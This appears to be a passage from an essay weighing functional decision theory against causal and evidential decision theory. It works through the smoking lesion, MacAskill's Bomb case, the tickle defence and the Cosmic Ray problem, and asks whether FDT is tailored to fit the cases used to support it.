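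A critic objected that FDT's followers in the original case could do better by following CDT. Heighn replied in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that following CDT wasn't an option, since the man was choosing only whether to have children. The critic is comparing two sons of the same father, and Heighn is comparing two families. CDT wins if we hold the father fixed, and FDT wins if we let him vary with the son. But whether to let him vary is what the two theories disagree about, so calling one comparison fair doesn't settle it. (Heighn's version also leaves no living CDT follower to do worse.)

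Schwarz finds the same difficulty in the definition of a fair problem as one where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. He asks what "depends" means. If it means the agent's behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do best. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT does best in many fair problems, which he calls tailored. That reading requires something close to FDT's own notion of dependence, so FDT's success in fair problems can't be independent evidence for that notion.

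### Judging by the prior

Demski proposes a more exact standard, which is to judge a policy by its expected utility under the prior, the probabilities that describe the problem before the agent has observed anything. The effect is easiest to see in MacAskill's Bomb case. An agent must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and Right costs $100. A predictor put the bomb in Left only because it predicted she would take Right, and it errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She knows all this, and will never face another predictor.

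FDT tells her to take Left. MacAskill thinks this is absurd and says it violates the basic principle that someone who knows for certain what each act will bring should choose the one with the better outcome. Under the prior, though, a policy of taking Left almost always leads to an empty box and saves $100, so it has the higher expected value unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a sensible bet after losing it. Heighn, in *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), also accepts the verdict and denies that every decision theory must obey MacAskill's principle.

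MacAskill also objects that following the standard would lead to silly choices in ordinary life. Suppose someone expects, based on her prior, to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tastes both and finds she prefers hummus. He says that, judged by the prior, she should still choose avocado. Demski convincingly replies that a policy can respond to information, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better under the prior than "always choose avocado".

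None of this yet distinguishes predictors from lesions. Bomb tests whether an agent should act on what she has seen, but a smoker has seen nothing relevant. Judged by the prior, smoking is the better policy if the lesion is independent of her policy, and the worse one if the two are sufficiently correlated and we count that correlation. MacAskill's critics and defenders have argued about Bomb at length without addressing this question.

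Another of Demski's proposals comes closer to giving such a reason. He thinks that a decision problem should come with a "construction", a well-specified way of putting agents into it. He prefers a single-player game drawn as a tree, where either chance or the player determines which branch is taken at each point. A lesion is then a move by chance, while a simulation of the player's choice is another point where her strategy applies. Her best strategy is to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, and the rule for finding that strategy does not include either verdict. Demski says that the 2017 paper "dropped the ball" by not including a setting of this kind.

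This draws the line precisely, but, as with the program-search version of FDT, the set-up already fixes how the lesion relates to the agent's choice. Nothing else in the tree determines the player's strategy, so the tree cannot represent a lesion that influences how people decide, which is the kind that worries an evidential decision theorist.

### The tickle defence and its price

The tickle defence may let EDT separate the two problems without any notion of dependence. Suppose that 95% of people with a craving to smoke have the lesion. Once an agent notices her craving, her chance of escaping cancer is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99%, or 5.9%, whether or not she smokes. Refraining is worth $59,000 and smoking is worth $60,000, so she smokes.

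The defence assumes that the lesion works through desires and that the agent can detect them. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed replied that the agent's real choice is then whether to try to smoke, and that trying is not evidence of the gene. Schwarz accepts this reply but still doubts the second assumption. Sylvester Kollin, a doctoral student at Stockholm University, thinks that Ahmed and Ellery Eells, who developed the defence, have convincing versions of it even for people who cannot fully introspect.

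The drawback, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that the agent two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. They are referring to Eells's developed version and a related procedure of Richard Jeffrey's, which in effect make the agent certain that she will two-box. If she already knows how she will decide, she learns nothing new about the forecast from her act.

But an agent who notices a craving learns much less than one who knows her decision. If she notices that she likes money, she learns almost nothing about what Newcomb's predictor foresaw, because one-boxers like money too. Her choice is still evidence about the box, so she can use the simple version of the defence to smoke and still take one box. Ahmed's position is similar. According to Schwarz, he endorses the tickle defence for smoking and also holds that EDT recommends cooperating in some prisoner's dilemmas. This version of EDT draws its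 own line between what an agent can notice before she decides and what only her decision reveals. For ordinary smokers and ordinary predictors, that line falls in the same place as FDT's.

### The advice to abandon the smoking lesion

FDT's supporters need the smoking lesion less than one might expect. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it. They object that the agent's ignorance of her own desires is contrived, and that the story misleads the EDT agent. If everyone around her follows EDT, nobody smokes, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion. For the correlation to be real, she must live among people who decide differently from her, and she must not know that they do.

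This weakens the tailoring charge, since people who bent a theory to get a verdict would be unlikely to advise others to ignore the problem that calls for it. But it also removes some of FDT's support. The abstract of the 2017 paper still lists the smoking lesion among FDT's successes. More importantly, Yudkowsky and Soares use it to answer the complaint that Newcomb's problem merely rewards irrational people. They say this may be a good explanation of EDT's success, because the smoking lesion independently shows that EDT is irrational, but that there is no such evidence against FDT. If EDT can "rightfully claim abuse" in the smoking lesion, as they later write, then the problem is no longer evidence against EDT. It also isn't fair by their own definition, since the EDT agent's beliefs are inaccurate.

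They offer other problems in its place. One is XOR blackmail, where the agent's act and the bad news have no common cause. Another, the Cosmic Ray Problem, looks more like the smoking case. An agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. An EDT agent who is almost sure she will take the $1 reasons that if she finds herself taking the $100, a ray must have struck her and she will end up $900 worse off. She therefore takes the $1. FDT and CDT agents take the $100.

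Here a cause of the act brings bad news, and it seems clear that she should ignore it. But that cause, the ray, bypasses her deliberation. She would learn nothing about rays from her decision function returning "take $100", as opposed to her body taking it. The case is a good reason to evaluate outputs instead of bodily movements, but not to ignore a lesion that affects the output itself.

Schwarz has a smoking case that avoids part of the confusion. In Smoking Lesion 2, a gene causes cancer and also a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Other people have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know it. Under EDT she should refrain, because refraining would be excellent evidence that she isn't a carrier. The correlation holds even if everyone follows EDT, since carriers smoke because of what they want. The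 case still requires that she not know her own desires, and Schwarz isn't certain that it is coherent.

Schwarz doesn't apply FDT to this case, but under the 2017 model, with its two decision functions, the agent holds the gene fixed and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have this case when they wrote their rule, yet the rule settles it without adjustment. But the rule doesn't give a reason for holding the gene fixed, and an evidential decision theorist who refrains from smoking will ask for one.

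### When fitting a theory to cases is a fault

FDT's supporters can reply that every decision theory relies partly on judgments about cases. Gibbard and Harper used the case of Solomon to argue for CDT, and few people would accept a theory that told them to give up a harmless pleasure for the sake of good news. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) argues that critics of the idea of fair problems apply a level of scrutiny to FDT that they would never apply to any other way of making decisions.

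Schwarz answers part of this by saying that the standard theories also rest on general arguments, above all on theorems like the one Yudkowsky and Soares borrow from Joyce. He asks which of CDT's conditions on preference FDT rejects. Joyce's theorem seems not to fit FDT, because it requires an agent who supposes an act to suppose that she performs it. In a blackmail case, an FDT agent who supposes that FDT outputs "refuse" mostly imagines that no blackmail letter came, and so that she never refused anything.

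Using cases to build a theory is harmless if the theory is then tested on other cases, but it becomes a fault when some part of the theory can be adjusted for each problem and its supporters count each problem as a success. A curve with as many adjustable parameters as data points can be made to pass through all of them, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. FDT's formula is the same for every problem, so the graph is the part that might be adjusted in this way.

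Yudkowsky and Soares draw their graphs by the same pattern for Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus, two kinds of blackmail, and Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if that person seems likely to pay $1,000 afterwards. They draw an arrow to whatever models the agent's reasoning, but not to termites or lesions, which is more disciplined than listing verdicts. But each of these problems specifies either that someone predicts the agent well or that no prediction is involved, so they test the line only where it is easy to draw. Other people raised the harder cases, such as forecasts based on nationality or on a surveyed gene. Demski is willing to build the theory around such cases, which is reasonable as long as nobody later cites the theory's answers to them as evidence that it is true.
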